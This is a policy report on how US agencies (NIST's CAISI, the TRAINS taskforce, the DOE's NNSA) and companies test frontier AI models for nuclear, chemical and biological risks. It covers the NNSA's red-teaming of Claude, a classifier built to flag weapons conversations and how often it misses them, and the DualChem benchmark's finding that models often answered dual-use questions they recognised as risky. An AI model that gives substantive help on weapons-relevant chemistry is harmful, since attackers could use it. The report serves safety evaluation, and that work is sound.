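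Several agencies may have joined in those two months. NIST may also have counted differently, since a "participant" need not be a member. The founding list has about eight names, counting the NIST office and every named part of a department separately. That is still too few, but adding the ten laboratories would bring the total to about 18. NIST did not name any newcomers, so outsiders cannot check NIST's figure.

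### The company agreements of May 5, 2026

The day after NIST added that note, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government test the companies' models before and after release and do related research. They also provide for information sharing and voluntary product improvements. NIST wrote that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

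Two sentences in the release concern other agencies. They say that evaluators from across government "may participate" in evaluations and "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS, and that the agreements "support testing in classified environments."

NIST did not report that any company had put a model on an approved system, or that any agency had supplied secret questions and people with security clearances to run a test. An agreement that allows classified testing is not evidence that any has taken place.

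The permission may still be useful. Google and Microsoft already sell cloud services that the government has approved for secret work, so they could run a model there for such a test. But NIST had only just announced the agreements containing the clause. Most or all of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI counted in the same release must have come earlier, so the clause cannot explain how CAISI ran them.

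In the wording about evaluators, "may participate" again describes a permission, while "regularly provide feedback" is a claim about what people actually do. The second phrase is the clearest official statement that the taskforce was active 18 months after its founding. NIST gave no example of the feedback, so it could be a laboratory's detailed criticism of a biology test or a few comments at a monthly meeting.

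According to NIST's release, CAISI tests the models and the TRAINS taskforce gives feedback. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead described TRAINS as a new group that would evaluate the models itself. The article correctly noted that TRAINS had not disclosed any benchmarks.

### The removal of the announcement

The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on May 11 that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, and that CAISI's site lacked the deleted details.

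Deleting the announcement did not cancel the agreement, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models. The removal also does not seem to have been aimed at the taskforce, because NIST's page about its founding was still online in late May, with the new note about its growth.

In June, NIST's list of the center's news still omitted the May 5 release, though it included the 2024 taskforce announcement. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal and reply by September 1. It is unclear whether Commerce has since restored the release. The public therefore knows about the agreements mainly from stored copies of the withdrawn page and press reports about it. The administration did not publish the agreements' details.

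### Who contributed to the evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, but NIST did not define what counted as one evaluation. Testing one model for hacking, biology and chemistry could count as one evaluation or three, so readers cannot tell from the total how many models CAISI examined.

NIST had published only about five evaluations by then. The first two, done jointly with Britain's AI Safety Institute, covered an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model a month later. CAISI then published reports on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

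Some of the five published evaluations may not be among the 40. NIST gives that figure for "such evaluations" right after describing tests under its agreements with developers, and it has announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the 40 include only tests under agreements, the public has seen two of them.

NIST is not known to have publicly credited a taskforce member in any of the 40-plus evaluations. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro list no taskforce member as a contributor. NIST announced the 2024 tests as the work of the American and British institutes, and published the first of them just before the taskforce was formed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the September 2025 tests as CAISI's work.

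NIST credits outsiders when it uses their work. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) acknowledges a private set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a science benchmark from OpenAI, and 285 hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. CAISI built another of the evaluation's nine benchmarks itself. All nine test general skills such as mathematics, programming and hacking, and none covers weapons.

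A later report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), fits the same pattern. It credits the British institute as a full partner and Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark. It does not mention the NSA or CISA, although both agencies specialize in cybersecurity.

This is weak evidence that members did nothing, because the published reports are a poor sample. Most cover Chinese models that anyone could download, and CAISI tested those largely on unclassified skills, so a laboratory's weapons chemist would have had little to add. If members helped with any tests, they were probably tests of unreleased American models, and NIST has published almost nothing about those.

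The company safety reports that Transformer checked do not fill the gap. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute, but none found by CAISI or any taskforce member.

Since June 2026 it has been even harder to see who contributed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out the following month, but the lack of a public credit after June is even weaker evidence than before that an agency did not contribute.

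### The taskforce's own record

TRAINS does not seem to have published anything under its own name. Individual members have tested AI models, sometimes directly with companies, but those tests are not necessarily the taskforce's work. The table compares what NIST promised in November 2024 with what has become public about the taskforce itself.

| Promise | Public record |
|---|---|
| Members lend expertise | PNNL named two representatives. NIST stated that evaluators regularly give feedback. |
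| Members lend infrastructure | No known example |
| Members lend resources | No known amount of money or number of staff |
| New evaluation methods and benchmarks | None credited to the taskforce |
| Joint risk assessments | None published, and no known count |
| Joint red-teaming exercises | None published, and no known count |
| More members | NIST stated that more than ten agencies take part, without naming the new ones. |

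The chemistry benchmark DualChem comes closest to the kind of product NIST promised, but a company, Scale, built it. Scale signed its research agreement with the office in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop credits the government with knowledge of the risks and "convening power," but does not mention TRAINS. Taskforce members may have helped choose the subject, but nobody has said so.

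### The case for convening without publishing

A taskforce can be useful without publishing anything. Suppose NIST staff write 200 chemistry questions from public sources, and an Energy Department expert who knows the old weapons files reviews them. The expert says 150 of them cover steps that have never stopped anyone, so NIST drops those and has a much better test. The Energy Department has transferred no money or documents, and the final report need not mention the review.

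Even this advice may be classified, because it reveals which steps are hard. If so, the expert could give it only to someone at NIST with the right clearance and need-to-know, which may be one reason CAISI advertised for cleared specialists. But a conversation in a secure room is much easier to arrange than a classified test, which also needs the model inside the room.

A standing group also saves time. A developer may hand over a model shortly before its release, which leaves a tester who finds something alarming little time to identify the right person at the NSA and prove a need-to-know. If the tester and that person already sit on the taskforce, much of that work has been done.

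The members also have their own reasons to take part, which partly makes up for the lack of a budget or a legal duty. The May agreements allow evaluators from other agencies to join CAISI's tests, so an agency that wants to know what an unreleased model can do may find it easier to go through CAISI than to negotiate with each company. In return, CAISI gets advice that it could not afford to buy.

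Some of the best results would be the least suitable for publication. An attacker who read a report that a certain model can solve a difficult step in making a nerve agent would know which model to use.

These are good reasons to keep findings secret, but they don't explain why so little is known about the taskforce's activity. NIST could probably say how many joint exercises the members held in a year, or how many staff they lent, without helping an attacker. It has already published how many evaluations it has done. The Federation of American Scientists warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence," and the same caution is reasonable when the public has to assume that the taskforce works.

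The government also seems to make important decisions about AI outside the taskforce. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline, and Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence. Its account of the first White House discussions names officials from the White House, the Treasury and Commerce, but none from Defense, Energy or Homeland Security, which provide most of the taskforce's members.

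Later that June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies, and argued for "allowing NSA and CAISI to work together." The two had been on the TRAINS taskforce together for 19 months, but Budd did not mention the taskforce in his letter. By November 2026 the White House had its own AI task force. It did not include CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026).

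## Nuclear tests: the Department of Energy works directly with companies

The Energy Department, a TRAINS member, was testing a frontier model before the taskforce existed. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. This is the best documented case of a US agency testing a frontier model in a classified setting. In its account of the work, Anthropic credits the NNSA and the department's laboratories, but not NIST.

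### What a company can test without secrets

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for relying on another agency. The correct answers to test questions are Restricted Data, and the people who know them work at the NNSA and the weapons laboratories. A company can hire a university virologist to test a model's biology, but universities don't employ warhead designers.

OpenAI described this limit in its *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report it released with its o1 model in December 2024. The report includes two sets of multiple-choice questions on nuclear subjects, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One has 222 questions on topics such as enrichment, reactor physics, the theft of nuclear material and weapons physics. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people seldom write down. With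 its safeguards on, o1 scored 70% on the harder set.

That score reflects substantial knowledge of nuclear engineering, but because OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data, it does not show whether the model could help someone past a step that has stopped real weapons programs. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but cautioned that it could not assess certain steps. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

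NIST would have the same problem and also a legal one, because Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and barred its distribution. Language models are trained on many of the same kinds of sources. If a NIST tester got a similar design from a model, the tester might have Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer and no way to recognize it.

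NIST can still help with the parts of a nuclear test that involve no secrets. Its staff know how to measure a model's abilities reliably, including how many times to repeat a question and how to compare scores between models. It can also obtain models through its agreements with developers.

### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

The two departments put an exchange of this kind in writing in the summer of 2024. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, was the last to sign, on August 22, two months before Biden's memorandum on AI. U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the testing as follows:

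| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, and Energy also runs tests | Energy runs tests |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not covered |

NIST had agreed before Biden's memorandum that the Department of Energy would lead nuclear testing, including the tests that use only public knowledge, so the memorandum did not take that work away from NIST.

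Commerce would mainly provide access. It would lead negotiations with AI companies to get models for both departments to test, and put Energy in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators. Energy would tell NIST about suitable computers, including classified cloud systems, and make its "best effort" to meet requests to use them.

The Department of Energy's most valuable promise was to "read in" Commerce staff on the results of classified tests, which means formally giving them access. It would do this only "as necessary and appropriate," and only for staff with clearances and a need-to-know. The promise covers only "outcomes and conclusions," so a cleared NIST employee might learn that a model had done alarmingly well without seeing the questions or the model's answers. The employee then could not judge how good the test was.

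The agreement creates no legal obligations and provides no money or staff. Each department pays its own costs and can withdraw with 30 days' notice. The agreement also lets both departments work with anyone else, so the NNSA could approach a company itself even though Commerce was supposed to lead the negotiations.

The agreement runs for five years, until August 2029, unless one side ends it early. It does not depend on Biden's memorandum, so Trump did not cancel it by rescinding that memorandum in June 2026. The departments planned to announce the agreement within 30 days and to publicize their joint work on a website, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) appeared on October 30, 69 days after the last signature. No joint nuclear test is publicly known to have followed.

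NIST signed another memorandum with the Department of Energy in 2026, but on a different subject. NIST describes it as a collaboration with the department's Office of Science on research that uses AI, under the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific discovery. The Office of Science does not run the nuclear weapons program.

### Red-teaming Claude

The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse the models for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The pilot program was due to run through February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

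Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs data centers for classified work. This suggests that the testers reached the model through an approved commercial cloud, so the NNSA would not have had to install it on a laboratory's own machines.

"Top secret" describes the system's security level, not what the testers typed into it. The testers probably drew on secret weapons knowledge, since that is the NNSA's main advantage over a company's own testers. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." But neither Smith's statement nor Anthropic's account shows that the questions contained Restricted Data.

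Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so the public doesn't know whether the testers got Claude to produce anything dangerous. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

The tests also came too late to affect at least one release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so by November the NNSA was testing a model anyone could already use. The findings could still improve the safeguards on that model and later ones. The pilot took much longer than the 30 days Biden's memorandum allowed for an initial evaluation, although the NNSA and Anthropic were working out how to run such tests as they went.

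The pilot could plausibly count as the nuclear evaluation of a frontier model that Biden required by April 22, 2025. This is hard to confirm because the Department of Energy had to report on its evaluations to the president, not the public.

### Turning secret findings into a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. The NNSA first had to tell the company what to look for without revealing secrets, so it drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

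Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much like a spam filter. For example, it should let through a question about how hospitals store radioactive material but not a request for help hiding a purchase of enriched uranium.

To check the classifier, the two sides needed conversations that both could look at. The NNSA could not hand over secret material, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' chats. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

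This is a practical way to report secret results to engineers without clearances. The NNSA did not have to explain why an indicator mattered or show Anthropic the red-teaming transcripts. But Anthropic had to trust that the list was right, and nobody outside the NNSA could check whether it left out anything important.

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

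The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained few benign prompts. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which was 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would have no false alarms in a sample of 80 about 45% of the time.

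A false-positive rate of 1% would matter because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would flag nine or ten of them, along with about a thousand harmless ones.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on what Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) called a limited amount of Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

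The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying questions and did not know the classifier was running. These prompts are a better test than the artificial ones because the red-teamers were not trying to write clear examples for the classifier. However, Anthropic did not report how often the classifier raised false alarms or missed dangerous conversations in real traffic.

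Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the project achieved much. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarizes Khlaaf's objection that a model has only the information in its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater."

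Anthropic's published figures don't resolve this objection, because they measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, and the NNSA's findings on what Claude can do are secret. Khlaaf's argument goes too far if it means that a model without secret information is harmless. Phillips had no secret information either, and someone building a weapon also needs a lot of ordinary engineering. The NNSA also kept working with Anthropic after a year of testing, which suggests that it saw some risk worth guarding against in current or later models.

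Anthropic has said much less publicly about nuclear tests than about biological ones. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has about a page at most on nuclear and radiological risks, compared with about 13 pages on biological risks.

### Whether NIST took part

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that NIST had a role. Anthropic supplied the model and built the classifier, while the NNSA supplied the testers and indicators and did the checking. The red-teaming started four months before Commerce and Energy agreed that Commerce would lead negotiations for access to models. NIST's institute signed its own testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, so for a time two parts of the government dealt with the company separately.

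Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. NIST was not the channel for this either, although it writes guidance for AI developers. The forum has a group working on nuclear risks, but its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on the subject may themselves be hazardous, and the group releases material only after experts have reviewed it.

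NIST may still have received results in secret. The Department of Energy could have briefed cleared staff in a secure room under the 2024 agreement, which would leave no public record. Biden's 30-day sharing rule also applied from October 2024 to June 2026, subject to the usual secrecy limits.

The o1 case is better evidence that the arrangement was not working as planned, at least in its first months. OpenAI reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had both tested a version of o1 before its release. By December 2024, NIST had access to the model, the Department of Energy had the nuclear expertise, and the two had an agreement to cooperate. Yet OpenAI still wrote that a full test "will require" the department's help with nuclear evaluation. The department may have tested o1 later, or without OpenAI mentioning it, but there is no sign that NIST's access led to a nuclear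 evaluation.

NIST had agreed to leave nuclear tests to the Department of Energy, and Biden confirmed the arrangement, so it would be unfair to say that Energy's NNSA took over NIST's job. But Energy also got its own access to Claude, which was the one thing NIST was supposed to provide.

### OpenAI and the weapons laboratories

OpenAI also worked directly with the weapons laboratories, although mainly so that the labs could use its models. In early 2025 it announced an agreement covering Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, researchers would use its technology for work such as protecting the power grid and studying disease. The agreement also included a program to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

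Los Alamos later put frontier models on Venado, a supercomputer that it inaugurated in 2024 and uses for classified work. NNSA reported that the laboratory was among the first in the federal government to build relationships with AI companies, including OpenAI.

Using a model for weapons research is different from testing whether it could help an attacker. A physicist who asks a model to speed up a simulation learns little about what it would tell a terrorist. But the laboratory already has a frontier model on a classified machine and staff who know how nuclear weapons work, which is much of what a classified test requires. Those staff could red-team the model without NIST's help, though the NNSA's description of Venado concerns the models' use in research.

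### The government's break with Anthropic

In late February 2026, a dispute with the Pentagon unrelated to nuclear tests put the NNSA's partnership with Anthropic in doubt. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded to use it for any lawful purpose. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

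An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not address whether testing Claude for dangerous abilities counted as using it. The case for exempting such testing is strong, since a government that considers a company risky has more reason to test its models. But a red-teaming program still needs the company's cooperation and an approved system to run the model on.

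By September the administration was divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the Pentagon was keeping Anthropic on its blacklist despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Later that month a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude.

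NIST's office, by contrast, seems to have tested an Anthropic model as late as June 2026. The dispute might have affected nuclear testing less if that testing had been done under NIST's agreements with companies, as the 2024 memorandum of understanding envisioned, although Trump's order applied to every agency.

### How much capacity the NNSA had

The NNSA's computing capacity has grown since the Claude pilot. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information classified up to Secret/Restricted Data. It was the first cloud approved to handle such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, and it connects the laboratories with the plants that make weapons parts.

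Such a system could make it much easier to test models for nuclear dangers. Weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore could question the same model without traveling, and a company that already offers its models through Amazon might find it easier to install them there. But the NNSA's list of uses covers product development, engineering, simulation, data analysis and work for the Genesis Mission, not testing companies' models for danger. Such tests would have to compete with weapons work for space on the machines.

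In February 2025 the administration dismissed hundreds of NNSA employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The classifier came out six months later, so the dismissals did not end the work with Anthropic, though they may have delayed it. The dismissals applied to federal employees, while most scientists at the weapons laboratories work for contractors.

The cost of the testing is not public, and Anthropic's account does not give the number of NNSA staff who took part. The documented work would not have needed a large team. The NNSA tested two named models from one company over about a year, wrote a list of indicators and checked labels on a few hundred prompts.

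That is more capacity to test for nuclear risk than any other TRAINS member has publicly shown, but it falls well short of the 30-day evaluations that Biden asked for. Several companies release new models every few months, so the NNSA would need automated tests or many more testers to keep up.

The capacity served Anthropic and the NNSA, with no visible benefit to NIST. As a result, NIST most lacks a way to check public tests against secret ones. If the NNSA gave the same models both its classified tests and OpenAI's 309 unclassified questions, it could find out whether a high score on the public questions predicts dangerous ability. NIST could then use the public questions with more confidence, even if the NNSA shared only how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

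## Chemical and biological tests: Energy, Homeland Security and NIH

The Department of Energy was the obvious agency to lead nuclear testing, but no single agency covers chemical and biological weapons. Most of the underlying science is public, and several agencies each know part of the rest. In October 2024 President Biden gave NIST the lead on unclassified tests, but the agencies still had to design the classified ones.

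### Why no agency owns the subject

Much of the relevant chemistry and biology is in textbooks and journals, since the same knowledge is used to make medicines, pesticides and vaccines. The Atomic Energy Act makes warhead design secret from the start, but no law does the same for this knowledge. If a model gives a NIST chemist a disturbing answer, that answer is therefore much less likely to be classified than one given to a nuclear tester.

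The sensitive part is knowing which steps matter. Intelligence agencies know some of the points at which weapons programs and terrorist groups have failed. The executive order on classified information lets officials classify a list of those points, even if every item on it is public, when the list reveals a connection that the separate items do not.

Several agencies have parts of this knowledge. Some of Energy's national laboratories study biological and chemical threats as well as nuclear ones. The Army has long had laboratories in Maryland for defense against biological and chemical weapons, and Homeland Security has a biodefense laboratory there too. NIH employs and funds many of the country's infectious-disease researchers.

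Chemical and biological weapons also need different experts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio* notes that a pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. Making large quantities is therefore a bigger part of the problem for a chemical attacker, and a virologist may know little about it.

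### Tests that could look like weapons research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban these weapons. They allow countries to work with dangerous microbes or toxic chemicals to protect people, in quantities that suit that aim, but not to make weapons. Testing an AI model to prevent misuse is a protective purpose, so such tests are probably lawful, although other governments cannot tell what secret work is for.

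A thorough classified test would contain questions about the steps that stopped earlier weapons makers, the correct answers, and records of a powerful model's attempts to answer the questions. If the model found a new way past one of those steps, the testers would have a secret file containing a solution to a weapons problem, and foreign officials who heard about it could reasonably question its purpose.

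The United States has already had a dispute of this kind. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that a Defense Department agency had secretly built a small plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could make biological weapons that way unnoticed. The staff made only harmless microbes, and officials said the work was defensive. Some arms-control experts thought that this and related projects came too close to what the treaty bans.

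To prevent such a misunderstanding, agencies could, for example, use only written questions or have treaty lawyers review each test in advance. However, written questions cannot establish whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Unclassified tests by a civilian agency such as NIST are easier to explain to other governments, which is a reason to learn as much as possible from those first.

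### The roadmap and the pilot project

It is unclear whether the agencies finished the roadmap for classified tests, due on May 22, 2025, or whether Energy set up its pilot project, due two months later. Under the White House memorandum (2024), the roadmap was to go to the national security adviser, so the agencies could have finished it without any public record.

The White House office that was to receive the roadmap was losing people around the deadline. Trump had removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, three weeks earlier, and the day after the deadline the White House put dozens of National Security Council staff on leave. Even if the agencies delivered the roadmap on time, there may have been few people left to act on it.

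Energy had to test a particular model for nuclear risks, but not for the pilot project, so the pilot could have taken many forms. Energy could plausibly have met the requirement by assigning a few biologists to computers its nuclear testers already used. Proof that the pilot existed would therefore not show that anyone had tested a model.

When Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026, he also rescinded "associated guidance," according to the White House text, which might include a finished roadmap. Energy could still continue a pilot project under its 2024 agreement with Commerce, which includes classified chemical and biological tests, but NIST could not require it to do so.

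### Energy, Defense and NIH

Los Alamos, one of Energy's laboratories, was working with OpenAI on biological tests before Biden signed the memorandum. In July 2024 they announced a study of whether a model that can see and speak helps people with ordinary laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, that were harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work. Los Alamos was to contribute scientists and laboratories, while OpenAI supplied the model. As with the nuclear work on Claude, an Energy laboratory and a company arranged the project between themselves.

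The Defense Department had a smaller part in the plan for classified tests because the other agencies only had to consult it on the roadmap. That seems a small role for a department whose laboratories study how chemical and biological agents behave and how to protect soldiers from them. Biden also told the department to support the use of supercomputers and AI for biosecurity, but that work does not measure what a general-purpose model can do.

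NIH is an unusual member of the TRAINS taskforce because its main work is not security. Its scientists could probably help most with the unclassified testing that NIST does itself. They could write questions about published virology or judge whether a model's suggested procedure would work, and neither task requires a secure room.

NIH has had fewer staff available since 2025. That March, its parent department announced plans to cut about 1,200 NIH jobs. A month later, NIH halted research at its high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where staff studied dangerous viruses. It is unclear whether these cuts affected any work for NIST, or what NIH and Defense have contributed to NIST's chemical and biological tests.

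### Homeland Security's weapons office closes

In 2024, Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office published a report on how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as Biden's 2023 order on AI had required. The report contained recommendations rather than test results, but it shows that the office had studied the problem before the memorandum gave the department a part in classified tests.

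The Trump administration planned to dissolve the office in its 2026 budget, then proposed in the 2027 budget to move it into CISA, the department's cyber agency, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026) lists the reorganization as a $40 million cut. CISA would have been an odd place for specialists in biological and chemical threats, and it was facing a much larger cut of its own.

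Congress instead moved the office's functions, money and staff to other parts of Homeland Security through the department's 2026 spending act, which became law on April 30, 2026 (Coyle, 2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*). A civil-service coordinator now oversees the work in place of an assistant secretary. Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense but expects the work to lose influence in the department.

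Much of the money went to work unrelated to AI testing. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists $137.7 million from the former office for 2026 under grants, education, training and exercises at FEMA, the emergency management agency. Of that, $83.7 million is for a biological support program. Another $38 million, for buying radiation detectors, went to Customs and Border Protection, according to *Homeland Security*, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the bill.

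NIST had therefore probably lost its most obvious contact at Homeland Security for these weapons before Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, five weeks after the act became law. The specialists may still work at the department and may still help. Not all the expertise depended on the closed office, because the department's Science and Technology Directorate, which is responsible for the biodefense laboratory, submitted its own budget request for 2027.

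### DualChem

NIST's office has also obtained expertise from a company, Scale AI, through a research agreement. The agreement's first product, DualChem, is about "dual-use" chemistry, which people can use for good or harm.

DualChem has 600 questions on designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the product, and managing information. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

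NIST's office and other government experts advised on the scope and the categories of questions. Scale has not named the other experts' agencies, so it is unclear whether any came from Energy, Defense or Homeland Security.

A DualChem question could come from a graduate student or from someone planning an attack, whereas many safety benchmarks consist of plainly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, gave FedScoop the example of a question about making a protein, since the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested more than 30 models, as well as people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry.

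| Who answered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 50% |
| Best models | 67% |
| People with bachelor's degrees, without AI | 32% |
| People with bachelor's degrees, with AI | 48% |

AI help raised the graduates' accuracy by 16 percentage points, or about half, but they still did no better than the average model did alone. If the graduates and the models answered questions of similar difficulty, the graduates' own knowledge added little, and someone with less training might do nearly as well by copying the model's answers. Sehwag's announcement does not compare the scores with those of experienced chemists, so 67% could be above or below a professional's score.

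Scale also found that models often recognized a question as dual-use but usually gave a substantive answer anyway. Answering is not always a mistake, since a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemistry students. But Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a risk was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. This is a concern for developers that rely on a model's own judgment to block dangerous chemistry questions.

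NIST could not pay Scale for the benchmark, because this type of research agreement lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project, but not money. Scale therefore had to fund its share of the work from other sources. It has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells testing services to governments. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects the government cares about.

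Scale solved a staffing problem for NIST by finding the chemists and testing dozens of models. Its experts didn't need security clearances to write questions about public chemistry. But a company cannot determine by itself which steps have stopped real weapons makers. Government experts who know may have steered Scale toward useful topics, but they could not have told uncleared question writers the classified reasons for their advice.

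NIST also has to consider Scale's other interests. The company sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. These ties are a reason for the government to check the scores itself, though they do not mean that Scale skewed DualChem. Fenkell said that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

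The government's ability to check later models also depends on keeping the questions out of their training data. Fenkell said Scale had held the data back because models can learn to do well on widely distributed tests. But if Scale tested commercial models in the usual way, over the internet, it sent the questions to the developers' servers, so the secrecy of the questions depends partly on the companies whose models the benchmark is supposed to test.

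### What stand-in questions can show

DualChem is a set of public questions meant to indicate how a model would do on secret problems. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a well-known set of the same kind. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned in its 2024 response to a NIST request for advice that people can easily read too much into a model's success on a specific task.

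Stand-in tests can rule out danger only when a model fails them. In 2026, the private evaluator SecureBio tested an unreleased model with the model's filter for biological content turned off. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's fixed sets of knowledge questions. Its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

Harder questions can help for a time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguished between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real risks. These gains are a reason for concern, but the link to real risk is still a theory that a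 public benchmark cannot confirm.

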